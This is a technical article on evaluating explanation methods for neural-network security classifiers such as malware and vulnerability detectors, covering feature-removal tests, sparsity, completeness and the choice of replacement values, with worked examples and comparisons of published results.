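# How to evaluate explanations of neural-network security classifiers: conciseness, sparsity and completeness

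## Security classifiers, relevance scores and the three measures

A security classifier is a neural network that labels an input as dangerous or harmless. It may label an Android app, a PDF file or a network connection as malicious or benign, or a piece of source code as vulnerable or not. These networks can be very accurate, but they give the analyst only a verdict and a score, with no indication of what in the input led to them. Explanation methods are meant to show this by giving every feature of the input a number for its part in the verdict. Many such methods exist, and they often point to different features for the same file and verdict, so anyone who wants to use one needs a way to tell good explanations from bad.

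In *Don't Paint It Black* (June 2019), Warnecke, Arp and two colleagues at TU Braunschweig proposed a way to evaluate explanations and compared six explanation methods on four security classifiers. Three of their measures concern the quality of the explanations. Conciseness measures whether the top-ranked features drive the prediction, sparsity whether a person could read the result, and completeness whether the method works on every input.

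A file must be converted into numbers before a neural network can process it. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common form, a vector in which each position holds one measurable property of the sample. For a PDF file, one position might hold the number of JavaScript elements. For an Android app, a position might hold 1 if the app requests permission to send text messages and 0 otherwise. Other classifiers take a sequence as input, such as a program's instructions in order, and each position in the sequence is a feature.

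The network turns this vector into one score per class. A final step, the softmax, scales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the result is 0.97 for malicious and 0.03 for benign, the verdict is "malicious", and 0.97 is the score to track when removing features.

### Relevance vectors and their uses

For an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and the network's prediction on it, an explanation method returns a relevance vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$ with one number per feature. A positive number means that the feature supports the prediction, and a negative number means that it counts against it. Suppose a network flags an app as malicious, and the explanation gives 0.9 to the permission to send text messages, 0.4 to a call that reads the SIM card's country, 0.02 to internet access and −0.3 to the touchscreen. The text-message permission then supports the prediction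 most, and the touchscreen feature counts against it. The signs are relative to the prediction, so if the network calls an app benign, a positive number means that the feature is evidence that the app is harmless. Each vector explains the prediction for one input, so the same feature may have a different relevance in another app.

The most common use of explanations is triage. An analyst with a queue of alerts wants to know why the classifier flagged a file before spending hours investigating it. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) placed 58% of the studies they reviewed in the category that covers this kind of help for the model's users. They found user studies in only 14% of cases, which is one reason the field relies so heavily on measures that a program can compute without human subjects.

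Explanations can also help audit the classifier itself. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2020), the revised version of the 2019 paper, examines which features drove the verdicts of a PDF malware detector. The two most influential were counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript occurred in 88% of the malicious files in the dataset and about 6% of the benign ones, so the network had learned a sensible but limited pattern, and an attacker who hid or avoided JavaScript might evade it. The explanations also gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in the document. This is an artefact, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but is unrelated to security.

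A third use of explanations is to repair the classifier. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) used explanations to find the five features that contributed most to each error of a PDF malware classifier. They then generated extra training samples with random values for those features and retrained the network. On 3,000 test files, missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false alarms fell from 13 to 5.

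All of these uses depend on the explanation being right, yet explanation methods can disagree sharply. Warnecke and colleagues show a snippet of C code that copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50, which a classifier correctly flagged as vulnerable. One method, Integrated Gradients, attributed the verdict to a call to `wmemset`, which fills the source array. Another, LIME, attributed it to the call to `memmove`, which does the copying, and marked `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. LIME's explanation matches what a programmer would point to, since the overflow happens at `memmove`. That doesn't make it right, because an explanation is supposed to identify what the network used, which may differ from what a programmer would use to find the bug.

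### Six ways to compute relevance

White-box methods use the network's weights. Black-box methods work without access to the network's internals, by querying it on altered copies of the input and inferring from the outputs which features matter. Warnecke and colleagues chose three methods of each kind, all of which work on the three network types common in security.

**Gradients** is the simplest white-box method. The relevance of a feature is the partial derivative of the output score with respect to that feature, or how fast the score would change if the feature changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

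The weakness of a derivative is that it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Suppose a malware score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as some feature goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 1 from there on. For a file in which the feature equals 1, the slope is zero, and the only feature that matters gets no relevance. **Integrated Gradients** (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual input $x$:

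$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the network's score for the class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the feature gets a relevance of 1, which is the whole score. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps for three of their classifiers and 256 for the fourth.

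**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) comes from image recognition. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used it to split a classifier's decision among single pixels. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and received three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, those two receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer. The variant that Warnecke and colleagues used adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by numbers near zero, so the totals match only approximately.

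**LIME** is the model for the black-box methods. Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around it. For a security classifier the procedure starts by making $l$ perturbations $\tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_l$, copies of the input with randomly chosen features set to zero. The network scores each copy, and LIME then looks for the linear function $g$ that best reproduces those scores:

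$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{j=1}^{l} \pi_x(\tilde{x}_j)\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_j) - g(\tilde{x}_j)\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. A linear function has one coefficient per feature, and the relevances come from these coefficients. If the score drops whenever a permission is missing, that permission gets a large positive coefficient. Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME with 500 perturbations per input.

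**KernelSHAP** solves the same regression with a different weighting. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived a weight function for which the coefficients are Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the score changes when the feature joins a set of other features, over all such sets. With 135 features there are more than $10^{40}$ sets, so KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample.

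**LEMNA** is the only one of the six methods designed for security. Guo and colleagues objected to LIME's assumptions that the network behaves linearly around the input and that features act independently. They fit a mixture of several linear models instead of one, and take the relevances from the component that fits best near the input. They also impose a constraint, the fused lasso, which caps the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features and so pushes them towards the same score. In their example, a product review, LEMNA picks out the phrase "not worth the price" where a plain linear model would pick "not". Grouping features this way is reasonable for machine code, where an instruction often means little without the ones beside it, but it makes explanations less sparse because whole stretches of code are marked as relevant together.

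When the measures were published, researchers disagreed about whether to use white-box or black-box explanation methods. Guo and colleagues argued that black-box methods suit security better, because people often use pre-trained networks whose architecture, weights or training data are not all available. Warnecke and colleagues replied that a stand-alone malware detector computes its predictions and explanations on the same machine, so the weights are available. Each side is right about its own case, since an auditor who tests a remote service can only send queries, while a developer has no reason to ignore the weights. The terms also vary between papers. Nadeem and colleagues call a *model* white-box if people can interpret it directly, like a decision tree, so by their definition every neural network is a black box.

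### The four test systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published classifiers and trained them on the original datasets.

| System | Flags | Input features | Network | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of yes/no properties of the app | Multilayer perceptron, two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 129,013 apps | 0.980 |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes/no properties of the document | Multilayer perceptron, two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files | 0.994 |
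| DAMD | Android malware | The app's bytecode instructions, up to about 520,000 | Convolutional network, six layers | 863 benign and 1,260 malicious apps | 0.949 |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C/C++ code | 50 code tokens | Recurrent network, five layers | 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable | 0.908 |

In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of network, every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer. A convolutional network slides small filters along the input to find local patterns. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step, retaining information from earlier steps.

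The inputs differ more than the networks do. Drebin+ takes features from an app's manifest, such as requested permissions and hardware, and from its code, such as suspicious system calls and network addresses. Its inputs have thousands of dimensions according to the 2020 paper, but hundreds of thousands according to Warnecke's doctoral thesis, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), which adds that any one app has only a few of these features. Mimicus+ reduces counts and positions to yes-or-no values, so its feature "count of JavaScript elements" records only whether there are any. DAMD takes in whole programs, and the 2020 paper gives the size of its largest sample as 520,000 features in one place and 530,000 in another. VulDeePecker cuts or pads every snippet to 50 tokens and replaces names chosen by the programmer with placeholders such as `VAR0`.

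These are small networks from 2017 and 2018, and their accuracies can mislead. About 74% of the VulDeePecker snippets are not vulnerable, so a program that called every snippet safe would score 0.74. The network also misses about a fifth of the vulnerable snippets. It is still a usable test case, because a good explanation should expose a classifier's faults. The explanations for VulDeePecker highlight semicolons and brackets, which may be because the network has overfitted its training data rather than because the explanation method is poor.

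### How the measures arose, and what their names mean

Guo and colleagues introduced to this field the idea of testing an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highest. In their "feature deduction test", they blanked the top features of each sample and counted how many samples kept their label. Warnecke and colleagues adopted the test in 2019, but recorded the score of the original class instead of the label, and called the property conciseness. Their other measures were sparsity, completeness and efficiency (how long an explanation takes to compute). They designed the measures while arguing for white-box methods in the same paper.

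The 2020 version kept all four criteria and added stability and robustness. A method is stable if repeated runs on the same input pick the same top features, and robust if an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the prediction by tampering with the input. Conciseness was renamed "descriptive accuracy" and sparsity "descriptive sparsity". The removal test changed only in name, and all 24 of its summary scores, for six methods on four systems, are identical in the two versions after rounding. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, still uses the 2020 names and describes a framework, E-XAI, that applies all six criteria to three network-intrusion datasets.

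**Conciseness** is how far removing the top-ranked features lowers the network's score for its original verdict. The remaining score is called "descriptive accuracy" and, despite the name, lower is better. In the 2020 paper's summary, IG has a descriptive accuracy of 0.431 and KernelSHAP 0.823, so IG is much better on this measure. For some related measures, higher is better. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scores faithfulness, the property that an explanation reports what the network relied on, by correlating the features' relevances with their effect on the network's probabilities.

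An explanation is concise in this sense if the features at the top of its ranking are the ones that matter, even if it gives some relevance to every feature. Elsewhere, "concise" usually means short. Shreekumar and colleagues, for example, call an explanation concise when it picks out only a small subset of the features, which is sparsity.

**Sparsity** is the degree to which an explanation gives high relevance to a few features and almost none to the rest. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) takes its definition of sparsity from Warnecke and colleagues and describes it as the opposite of verbosity.

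Several of these methods began in image recognition, where an explanation can mark thousands of pixels and still be easy to read. The relevance vector is shown as a coloured overlay, which a viewer takes in at a glance because neighbouring pixels form shapes. Errors at the edges do little harm. Guo and colleagues show a picture of an orange whose explanation is still clear although the highlighted pixels are somewhat off at the rim. A list of permissions or instructions forms no such shapes, so the analyst has to read the entries one by one and work out what each of them does. At one second per instruction, the largest DAMD sample would take six days to read. A single wrongly marked byte can also mislead the analyst.

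**Completeness** is a method's ability to give a usable explanation for every input, rather than a row of zeros, for example. It describes the method as a whole, not any single explanation. It matters in security because an attacker can choose the inputs and has reason to pick one that the analyst's tool cannot explain.

Completeness also has an older, unrelated meaning in attribution theory. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method complete if the relevances add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, still lists completeness among the axioms that single out IG. IG is complete in both senses, so praise for its completeness may refer to either.

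## Running the feature-removal test for conciseness

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, ran five explanation methods on one Android app that a classifier had flagged as malware. LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence for the verdict, SHAP counted it as evidence against, and LEMNA ranked it first. One way to settle this is to remove the permission from the input, rerun the classifier and see whether the malware score falls. The feature-removal test does this for a whole ranking, starting with the highest-ranked feature.

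### LEMNA's three tests

In 2018, Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA and LIME using three tests, including the feature deduction test. They used a PDF malware classifier with 135 yes/no features and a recurrent network that reads up to 200 bytes of machine code and marks where a function begins, an early step in reverse-engineering a program. They trained four versions of the recurrent network, one for each compiler optimisation level, and ran their tests on the 30% of the data they had held back from training.

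Three altered samples were built from each test sample, using the top features of its explanation. The *deduction test* sets those features to zero, which should make the sample lose its label if the explanation is right. The *augmentation test* copies their values into a random sample of the opposite class, which should then get the explained sample's label. The *synthetic test* keeps the top features and fills in all the others at random, which should leave the label unchanged. The score for each test is the share of altered samples that get the explained sample's label, so a good explanation scores low on deduction and high on the other two.

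LEMNA did well on all three tests. On the function-start networks, zeroing its top 5 bytes (2.5% of a 200-byte sequence) cut the share of sequences that kept their label to 25% or lower, and zeroing 35 bytes cut it to almost zero. In the synthetic test, five features were enough to preserve the label in 85% to 90% of cases. On the PDF classifier, copying five features into a file of the opposite class flipped the label in 75% of test cases.

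With 25 features, on code compiled without optimisation, the shares were 5.79% for deduction, 93.94% for augmentation and 98.04% for the synthetic test. Guo and colleagues then changed one LEMNA setting at a time, using 300 perturbations instead of 500, four linear models in the mixture instead of six, or a fused-lasso limit ten times looser. Each of the three shares moved by less than one percentage point.

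### The procedure

Of the three tests, Warnecke and colleagues kept only deduction. In 2019 they called the averaged class score the "average remaining accuracy". Their 2020 revision gives the formula for the descriptive accuracy of a single sample:

$$DA_k(x, f_N) = f_N(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here $f_N$ is the network and $c$ is the class it predicted for the intact sample. The features $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the $k$ with the highest relevance, regardless of their position in the input vector. The test runs as follows.

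1. Run the network on the intact input and note the predicted class $c$.
2. Compute the relevance vector for that prediction and sort the features from the highest relevance to the lowest. Use the signed values. Strong counter-evidence has a large absolute value, and removing it pushes the score up.
3. Put the replacement value in place of the top $k$ features.
4. Run the network on the altered input and record the softmax score of class $c$, even if another class now wins.
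5. Repeat for $k = 1, 2, \ldots, F$, where $F$ is the largest number of features to remove. Keep the original ranking throughout.
6. For each $k$, average the recorded scores over all samples. Plotted against $k$, these averages form the removal curve.
7. Take the area under the curve and divide it by $F$, so that it lies between 0 and 1. A smaller area is better, because the score fell sooner.

The steps don't depend on how the relevances are computed, so they also work for networks that produce their own explanations, such as the one Shreekumar and colleagues built.

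A made-up detector shows the arithmetic. It has six yes/no features, and its malicious score is

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2.2 + 3\max(x_1, x_2) + 2x_3 - 0.3x_4$$

The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ can represent two ways of sending a text message, where having either one counts as much as having both. The detector ignores $x_5$ and $x_6$. An app with all six features has $z = 2.5$ and a score of 0.924, so the detector labels it "malicious". Suppose the explanation method returns the Shapley values of $z$ as the relevance vector $(1.5,\ 1.5,\ 2,\ -0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$. The ranking then begins with $x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

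| Features removed | $z$ | Malicious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| $x_3$, $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | −2.5 | 0.076 |

The mean of the three scores after removal is 0.440, the lowest for any order of three removals. The second removal does not change the score because $x_2$ still supplies the full 3 points. Such redundancy can mislead the test.

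The last step of the procedure can be done in more than one way. The figure of 0.440 is a plain mean over $k = 1, 2, 3$. Starting the curve at the intact input and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.582 from the same scores. With 40 removals, the two conventions differ by at most 0.0125, but on a short curve the gap can exceed the difference between two explanation methods.

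As Warnecke and colleagues point out, the curve ends at the score the network gives to an empty input. In the example, that score is 0.100, because $z = -2.2$ when all the features are removed.

Keeping only the deduction test also loses some information. An explanation that names only $x_1$ fails the deduction test, since the score stays at 0.924 without $x_1$. But copying $x_1$ into a harmless app that has only $x_4$ raises that app's malicious score from 0.076 to 0.622, so the explanation passes the augmentation test. An analyst may well want to know both whether a feature is necessary for the verdict, which deduction checks, and whether it is sufficient, which augmentation checks.

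### Results on the four systems

Warnecke and colleagues removed features differently depending on the kind of input. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they set the features to 0. For DAMD, they replaced the top instructions with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing. For VulDeePecker, they replaced each token's embedding (the 200 numbers that represent it inside the network) with zeros.

The curves cover the removal of up to 40 features, or up to 400 for DAMD. This limit is a different share of the input in each dataset: 40 of the 50 tokens in a VulDeePecker snippet, 40 of the 135 features in Mimicus+, and less than 0.1% of the largest DAMD app. The areas in the table below are therefore comparable only within a column. The brute-force row comes from the 2019 version.

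| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |
| Brute force | 0.474 | 0.208 | 0.518 | 0.568 | 0.442 |

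IG and LRP perform well on every system. Their lead over the other methods is largest on DAMD, where they are the only two of the six to lower the score substantially. LEMNA's 0.983 there means that replacing its 400 top-ranked instructions left the network about as confident as before. On Mimicus+, all three white-box methods brought the average score to zero after 25 features were removed.

The 2019 paper concluded that white-box methods did better, with features that had 30% more impact on average. That average is correct, but plain Gradients did badly on two of the systems. Gradients had a worse mean than LIME, and on VulDeePecker it also did worse than LEMNA. This is probably because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while replacing an instruction with a no-op is a large one. For someone choosing a tool, the results support IG and LRP specifically rather than white-box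 methods as a group.

Warnecke and colleagues illustrated the need for the removal test with a buffer-overflow snippet on which IG and LIME disagree, to find out which explanation better reflects the network. Averaged over the VulDeePecker data, the two methods are practically tied, with areas under the curve of 0.574 for IG and 0.571 for LIME, but equal areas can come from quite different features. Deciding between the two explanations of that snippet would require drawing a removal curve for each.

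### The brute-force comparison

The last row of the table belongs to a baseline that Warnecke and colleagues included in 2019 and left out of the 2020 tables. It removes each feature on its own and takes the drop in the score as the relevance:

$$r_i = f_N(x) - f_N(x \mid x_i = 0)$$

This method removes each feature separately and ranks the features by how much the score drops. No ranking can therefore beat it at $k = 1$, which makes it a demanding baseline, but IG still has a smaller area on three of the four systems.

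Brute force can do worse on longer curves because it never removes two features together. In the made-up detector, it gives $x_3$ a relevance of 0.302 but gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ zero, the same as the unused $x_5$ and $x_6$, because dropping either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing. If the program happens to rank the unused pair above $x_1$ and $x_2$, the mean score over three removals is 0.622 instead of 0.440. Such ties are common in practice, and whoever runs the test should decide how to break them, preferably at random and over several repetitions.

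The 2019 paper states that white-box methods always come close to brute force or beat it. This is true of IG and roughly true of LRP, but not of Gradients, which scored 0.858 against 0.518 on DAMD and 0.856 against 0.568 on VulDeePecker.

The main drawback of this method is its running time, because an input with $d$ features needs $d$ extra runs of the network. This took 517 seconds per app on DAMD, where IG needed less than a second, but only a fifth of a second on the 135 features of Mimicus+. For inputs of that size there is little reason to leave it out, because it gives a rough idea of how low the curve can go on that network.

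### Opposite findings on PDF malware

On PDF malware, Guo and colleagues found that LIME did no better than picking features at random and that LEMNA did much better. Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME clearly beat LEMNA, with an area of 0.257 for LIME and 0.405 for LEMNA (lower is better). Both groups used the same 135 yes/no features and, to within one file, the same number of malicious and benign documents, but their experiments differed in many other ways.

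| | Guo and colleagues | Warnecke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 100, 50 and 10 neurons | 200 and 200 neurons |
| Accuracy | 98.64% | 99.4% |
| Linear models in LEMNA's mixture | 6 | 3 |
| Perturbations per input | 500 | 500 |
| Other LIME settings | Not stated | Cosine similarity, L1 regularisation |
| Features removed | 5 to 75 | Up to 40 |
| What they recorded | Share of samples keeping their label | Average score of the original class |
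| Random control | Yes | No |

The number of linear models in the mixture is probably not the cause. Guo and colleagues saw hardly any change when they reduced it from six to four, although they report that check only for the function-start network.

The change of metric can't easily explain the reversal either. In a two-class network, a sample keeps its label only while the score of that class is at least 0.5, so the share of samples keeping their label is at most twice the average score. LIME's area of 0.257 therefore means that at most about half of the files kept their label, averaged along the curve. Guo and colleagues describe the PDF vectors as sparse, meaning that most entries are zero. Randomly chosen features would mostly be zero already, and it is hard to see how removing them could change the labels of half the files.

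Guo and colleagues blamed LIME's failure on the sparse vectors, which they said make the network's decision boundary too jagged for a linear model. They also measured the error between each method's approximation and the network's output, which on PDF files was 0.118 for LIME and 0.026 for LEMNA. But LIME did well on Mimicus+, which uses the same sparse features. A linear model can approximate the network poorly and still rank the features correctly, and the removal test uses only the ranking.

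That leaves the implementations, which there is a concrete reason to suspect. For the PDF classifier, the code that Guo and colleagues released, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, fits a related model, a Dirichlet process mixture regression, to a whole group of files instead of applying LEMNA. It uses the fused-lasso version only for the function-start network. The published PDF graphs are labelled fused lasso, and the PDF network in the repository has a slightly different accuracy (99.18%), so this code may not have produced those graphs.

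One detail in the 2018 paper does fit the group model better. For a malicious PDF in the paper, three of LEMNA's top five features have the value 0. LEMNA as described perturbs a file by switching features off, which reveals nothing about features that are already off. A model fitted to many files could learn about them. If the PDF results did come from such a model, then Warnecke and colleagues, who rebuilt LEMNA from the paper, tested a different method under the same name.

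The deduction test removes a feature by setting it to zero, which has no effect if the feature is already zero. Removing the top five features of that file therefore changes only two of them.

The later result for LIME deserves more weight because it can be compared with a brute-force area of 0.208 on the same network, and LIME comes fairly close to that. The question is still open for LEMNA. Running both groups' code on one network, with both metrics, would answer it.

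SHAP's position is also unsettled. Guo and colleagues tried it briefly and found it slow and worse than LIME, which agrees with its last place on Mimicus+. *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021) got a better result with SHAP when it ran deduction and augmentation tests on PDF detectors. In the augmentation test, copying a few of SHAP's top features from malicious files into benign ones changed the verdict to "malware" in more than 80% of cases. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the test was augmentation and the detectors were support vector machines and random forests, not neural networks. *PhilaeX* (2022) used the same pair of tests on the same two kinds of detector, and reporting both tests is good practice.

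### Choices that change the result

The maximum number of features removed affects the area more than it seems to. Warnecke and colleagues assume that an expert would typically look at ten features, or fifty for DAMD. Where the number is ten, an area computed over 40 removals depends mostly on features the expert would not read. A long range can also reduce the differences between methods. IG's curve on Mimicus+ reaches zero at 25 features, so the last 15 removals add nothing, and its area over the first 25 alone would be about 0.33 instead of 0.206. It helps to report the range with every area, along with the average score after 5 and 10 removals.

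Which explanation wins can depend on whether the test records the score or the label. In the made-up detector, removing the features in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ gives scores of 0.924, 0.378 and 0.076, with a mean of 0.459. The earlier order, which starts with $x_3$, is slightly better, with a mean of 0.440. But the new order flips the label after two removals and the earlier one needs three, so the new order does better on a test that uses labels. Fan and colleagues count label changes, so a higher number is better.

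The score is more informative because it also reflects partial losses of evidence. If the network is very confident, though, the curve can look flat even after much of the evidence is gone. For example, when $z$ drops from 8 to 5, the score only falls from 0.9997 to 0.993. Recording $z$ itself, the value before the softmax, avoids this problem.

*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) plots a third quantity, the classifier's accuracy after each removal. LRP did better than IG and DeepLift, a related white-box method, but on one intrusion dataset, CICIDS-2017, its accuracy curve stayed level or rose as the top features were removed. The paper suggests that all the features there contribute about equally, or that hidden relationships among them keep the accuracy up. Accuracy can also rise because the explanation was right. If the network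 misclassified a sample, removing the features that caused the error can correct the prediction. The score of the originally predicted class would fall in that case, as it should when the explanation is right.

For the same reason, the test can include misclassified samples, since it concerns what the network relied on, whether or not its verdict was correct. Warnecke and colleagues averaged over all samples. An analyst who wants to use explanations to repair a classifier should plot a separate curve for the errors, because a few hundred of them will barely affect an average over thousands of correct verdicts.

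Separate curves for each class are even more important. The Drebin collection contains 5,560 malicious apps, according to Fan and colleagues, out of the 129,013 apps used for Drebin+. If the average covers the dataset in its natural mix, about 96% of the verdicts in it are benign, and readers can learn very little from the areas in the Drebin+ column about how well a method explains a malware alert.

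Removing features also affects the two classes differently. Suppose the made-up detector classifies an app with only $x_4$ and $x_5$ as benign, with a score of 0.924. Removing both features lowers the benign score only to 0.900, because the detector also classifies an empty input as benign. The curve is therefore almost flat, however good the ranking is. In the DAMD data, 41% of the apps are benign. If their scores never changed, no method could get an area below about 0.41, and IG's 0.499 would be close to the best possible.

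Some benign verdicts change more readily when features are removed. Otherwise, the areas of about 0.45 on Drebin+ would be impossible, given the mix of apps. Warnecke and colleagues found that Drebin+ ties benign verdicts to the touchscreen feature, the app-launcher entry and the internet permission, which occur in both benign and malicious apps. Removing such an artefact can lower a benign score quickly.

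Finally, an area means little without a random ranking to compare it with. For the made-up detector, removing three features in random order gives a mean score of 0.786 on average, so 0.440 is clearly better than chance. Guo and colleagues ran a control of this kind, but Warnecke and colleagues did not, so their table doesn't show whether SHAP's 0.891 on Drebin+ is better than a random ranking.

A fair random control should draw only from the features present in the app and average the results over repeated draws. On Drebin+, a random draw from all the features would almost always pick one that the app lacks. Removing it would change nothing, so any explanation method would look good by comparison.

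## Choosing what replaces a removed feature, and telling when the test misleads

The removal test relies on the assumption that the score falls because the network has lost evidence for its verdict. But the score may fall for other reasons, such as the altered input resembling nothing in the training data, or the replacement value being evidence for the other class. The score may also stay high after an important feature is removed, because a second feature carries the same information. A few extra runs of the network will reveal signs of most of these failures.

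### What the replacement value means

Every position of the input vector must hold a number, so removing a feature means replacing its value, and most tests use zero. For a yes/no property such as a permission, zero means that the app lacks it. For a count, zero is an ordinary value that many files have. Network traffic measurements are often scaled first. If they are standardised, by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation, zero stands for the mean, so setting a connection's duration to zero makes it average. If they are scaled to the range from 0 to 1 instead, zero stands for the smallest value in the training data, and the same change makes the connection extremely short.

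Even for a yes/no feature, "absent" is different from "unknown". In the PDF data that Warnecke and colleagues used, JavaScript occurs in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones. Suppose a detector used only this feature and started from even odds. Finding JavaScript would make a file about 15 times as likely to be malicious as benign, and finding none would make it about 8 times as likely to be benign as malicious. Changing the feature from 1 to 0 would therefore change the odds by a factor of about 115, while treating it as unknown would change them by a factor of about 15. Zero is the right choice if an analyst wants to know what would happen had the attacker avoided JavaScript, but it exaggerates how much the detector gained from knowing about the JavaScript.

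| Replacement value | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yes/no properties | A real and sometimes extreme value for counts and measurements |
| No-op instruction | Program code | Long runs of no-ops may be rare in real programs |
| Training mean | Traffic measurements | Impossible for yes/no properties, since no app has 0.47 of a permission |
| Random value | Checking another choice | Often implausible, and varies from draw to draw |
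| Value from a random training sample | Most features | Ignores links between features, and needs averaging over draws |

Replacing a removed feature with values from training samples comes closest to treating it as unknown. In the toy detector, zeroing $x_3$ lowers the score from 0.924 to 0.622. If half of the training apps have $x_3$, drawing its value from the data gives each score half of the time, for an average of 0.773.

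Code tokens are harder to replace. Warnecke left occlusion-based explanation methods, which hide parts of the input, out of the comparison partly because it is unclear how to hide a token that the network represents as a vector. The removal test on VulDeePecker also has to hide tokens, and it replaces them with a vector of zeros, which may not correspond to any token. Using another token from the training data instead would at least give the network a vector it was trained on.

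The choice of replacement value can reverse a feature ranking even in a simple detector. Suppose the detector's score is $z = 2a + 0.5b$, where $a$ is the number of failed logins in a connection and $b$ is its duration in minutes. For a connection with $a = 1$ and $b = 6$, zeroing $a$ lowers the score by 2 and zeroing $b$ lowers it by 3, so duration ranks first. If the training means are 0.1 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, replacing each feature with its mean lowers the score by 1.8 and 0.5 respectively, so failed logins rank first.

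In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the replacement value matters for image classifiers. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs with the deletion metric, a removal test for pixels, and repeated the scoring with different replacement values. Their experiments used 11 values in all, including zero, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed so much that they consider the metric unreliable for comparing methods. The reverse procedure, insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels, gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution.

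They also found a trade-off. The replacement values that removed the most information, judged by how far the network's outputs fell, pushed the images furthest from the training data. Some values were not neutral, and the network confidently assigned a class to an image that contained nothing else. A security analyst can check for this in seconds by scoring an empty input. The toy detector gives an empty app a malicious score of 0.100, so it is 90% sure that the app is benign. A malware detector can hardly avoid this, because most of the features it relies on indicate harm, and an app without them looks benign.

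### Filling the gap with something plausible

A generative model can also supply the replacement. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) did this for photographs in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They masked the top-ranked 10% to 50% of an image and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the area as the network's second-choice class. The explanation is credited only if the network's prediction changes to that class. To compare this metric with simpler ones, they scaled all results to the range from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average explanation method and a random ranking. On three convolutional networks the gap was 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69, against 0.26, 0.18 and 0.32 for plain deletion. On a fourth network, a vision transformer, it was 0.57 against 0.19, but blurring the pixels did about as well.

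A wide gap shows that the metric separates explanations from noise, but not that it ranks the explanations correctly. In a study with 22 participants and 656 responses, people mostly preferred the explanations that the new metric scored higher, but people judge whether an explanation looks convincing, and the network may have used something else. Each method also affects its own score, because the score depends partly on how well the method's relevance maps match before and after the repainting.

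Picard and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a generator can put back the removed feature. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a correct explanation marks the snow. If the snow is removed and a generator fills the gap from its surroundings, it will paint more snow, and the husky score will stay high even though the explanation was right. Repainting the gap towards another class avoids this problem but adds evidence for that class, so a changed classification no longer measures only the effect of removing the snow.

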